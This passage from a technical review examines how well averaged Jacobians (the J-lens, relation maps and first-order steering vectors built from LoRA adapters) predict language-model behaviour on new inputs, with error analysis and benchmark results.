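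In another test, the model had to think of an item in a category and name it. Exchanging the J-lens directions of two items put the substituted item among the top five predictions in 88% of trials. The researchers then took ordinary concept vectors, built from average activations, and split each into a sparse combination of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, but exchanging it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at equal size.

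These are good reasons to think the lens finds directions the model uses, but they don't show how accurately $J_\ell\delta$ predicts the effect of a displacement on a new prompt. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model has nothing readable there or whether the averaged map fails over so many layers.

### Which directions survive the averaging

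Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that a mean Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians averaged. To illustrate this, they compare the top 100 singular values of the mean with those of individual Jacobians in four open models. Some difference is expected, since the largest singular value of a mean can't exceed the average of the individual largest values.

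They split the mean's response to a direction $v$ of length 1 into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the response over all contexts and token distances. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is near 1 if the response points the same way at nearby and distant later tokens, and $\rho_c$ is near 1 if it points the same way in different contexts. A direction with a strong effect in every context can therefore vanish from the lens if the effect points a different way in each one. The top singular vectors of a mean Jacobian favour consistent effects, such as those of a document's topic, over effects that depend on the surrounding text.

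The mean can predict poorly even when $\rho_c$ is high, because $\rho_c$ is mostly insensitive to differences in size. In the three-neuron example, the responses to the first input direction are $(2.169, -1.085)$ and $(-0.169, 0.085)$. They point in opposite directions, yet $\rho_c$ is 0.86 because the second is so short. The mean response, $(1, -0.5)$, is less than half the size of the first and points the opposite way from the second.

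A large singular value of $J_\ell$ also doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the predictions. The singular values measure change in the final residual stream, but the final normalization then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. If one entry has a scale of 1 and another has a scale of 0.05, a change of 3 in the second entry moves the normalized vector less than a change of 1 in the first.

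*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) relates the mean Jacobian to the fitted linear maps that Balogh used. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the mean Jacobian equals the slope of the best least-squares fit. For GELU with standard normal pre-activations, both are ½. For other distributions, they can differ. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is −1 on half the inputs and 3 on the rest, its mean slope is 0.5 and its fitted slope is 0.75.

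Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, with a few enormous entries. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the bias and estimate it in Qwen3-8B, where it is largest in early layers and shrinks towards the output. Their total adds a squared error in the output to a squared difference between slopes. Because these are different kinds of quantity, the total's trend across layers is more informative than its value.

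They also found that a small share of token pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' squared norm. Many of these pairs link a token to itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few tokens that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved its readouts of intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues likewise report that individual Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed, but they found that using the median instead of the mean made little difference in Sonnet 4.5.

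### Steering vectors from weight updates

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, average a different Jacobian. They start with LoRA adapters, small trained updates to a model's weights, each of which produces one behaviour. Multiplying adapter $k$ by a strength $s_k$ makes a layer's activation $h$ a function of the strengths as well as the input $x$:

$$h(x, s) \approx h(x, 0) + J_s(x)\,s .$$

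Column $k$ of $J_s$ is the direction in which the activation starts to move as adapter $k$ is switched on. Averaging $J_s$ over many prompts gives one fixed steering vector per behaviour, and adding the vectors combines the behaviours.

Their error analysis treats curvature and averaging separately. The curvature error is at most half the squared length of $s$ times a bound on the second derivatives. For the variation around the mean, they prove

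$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \|J_s(x_m) - \bar J_s\|^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}L^2Q^2,$$

where $L$ is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample and $Q$ bounds how fast $J_s$ changes with the input. The bound follows because the average squared distance from the mean is half the average squared distance between pairs. It assumes the worst case for every pair, so the actual variation may be much smaller. It also covers only the steered layer, not the model's later response.

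A second version of the method, HeRD-Merging, adds correction terms to the combined adapters and penalizes both sources of error. Its penalty for variation is the size of the responses' covariance divided by their mean squared length. This ratio is 0 when the responses are identical and 0.58 for the three-neuron responses above, so it detects the disagreement that $\rho_c$ mostly misses.

Kunda and colleagues trained adapters for elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language, then steered one layer towards every combination of the three. The table shows how often a classifier detected the requested styles.

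| Model | HeRD-Merging | Plain adapters | Best other steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 31.8% | 31.3% |
| Average | 46.4% | 42.6% | 30.3% |

Most of the average lead comes from Qwen. On Gemma, first-order steering produced analogies only 0.5% of the time. The HeRD adapters themselves produced the requested styles 79.9% of the time on average, and analogies 74.8% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the steering vectors. Linearization and averaging can't account for all of the loss, because the adapters changed every layer and the vectors changed only one.

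### Predicting the response to new inputs

Of these three uses, only the relation maps are a direct test of whether a mean Jacobian reproduces a model's output on new inputs. With a correction for size, they work when the inputs share a relation that the model handles almost linearly. A shared sentence pattern isn't enough, as the CEO relation shows. The relations that were hard in GPT-J also tended to be hard in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, so the failures are probably not specific to GPT-J.

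Averaging over more inputs gives a more precise estimate of the mean Jacobian, but the individual Jacobians still differ just as much. The relation maps stopped improving after about five examples, and the J-lens beat the other lenses with as few as ten prompts.

The published evidence on that variation is mostly indirect: the spread in the relation maps' size errors, the heavy tails, the comparison of singular values and an upper bound. A more direct test would take new inputs $x$ and realistic displacements $\delta$, then compare $\bar J\delta$, $J(x)\delta$ and the true change. The difference between $\bar J\delta$ and $J(x)\delta$ is the error from averaging, and the difference between $J(x)\delta$ and the true change is the error from curvature. Each comparison needs only one Jacobian-vector product and two ordinary runs of the model.
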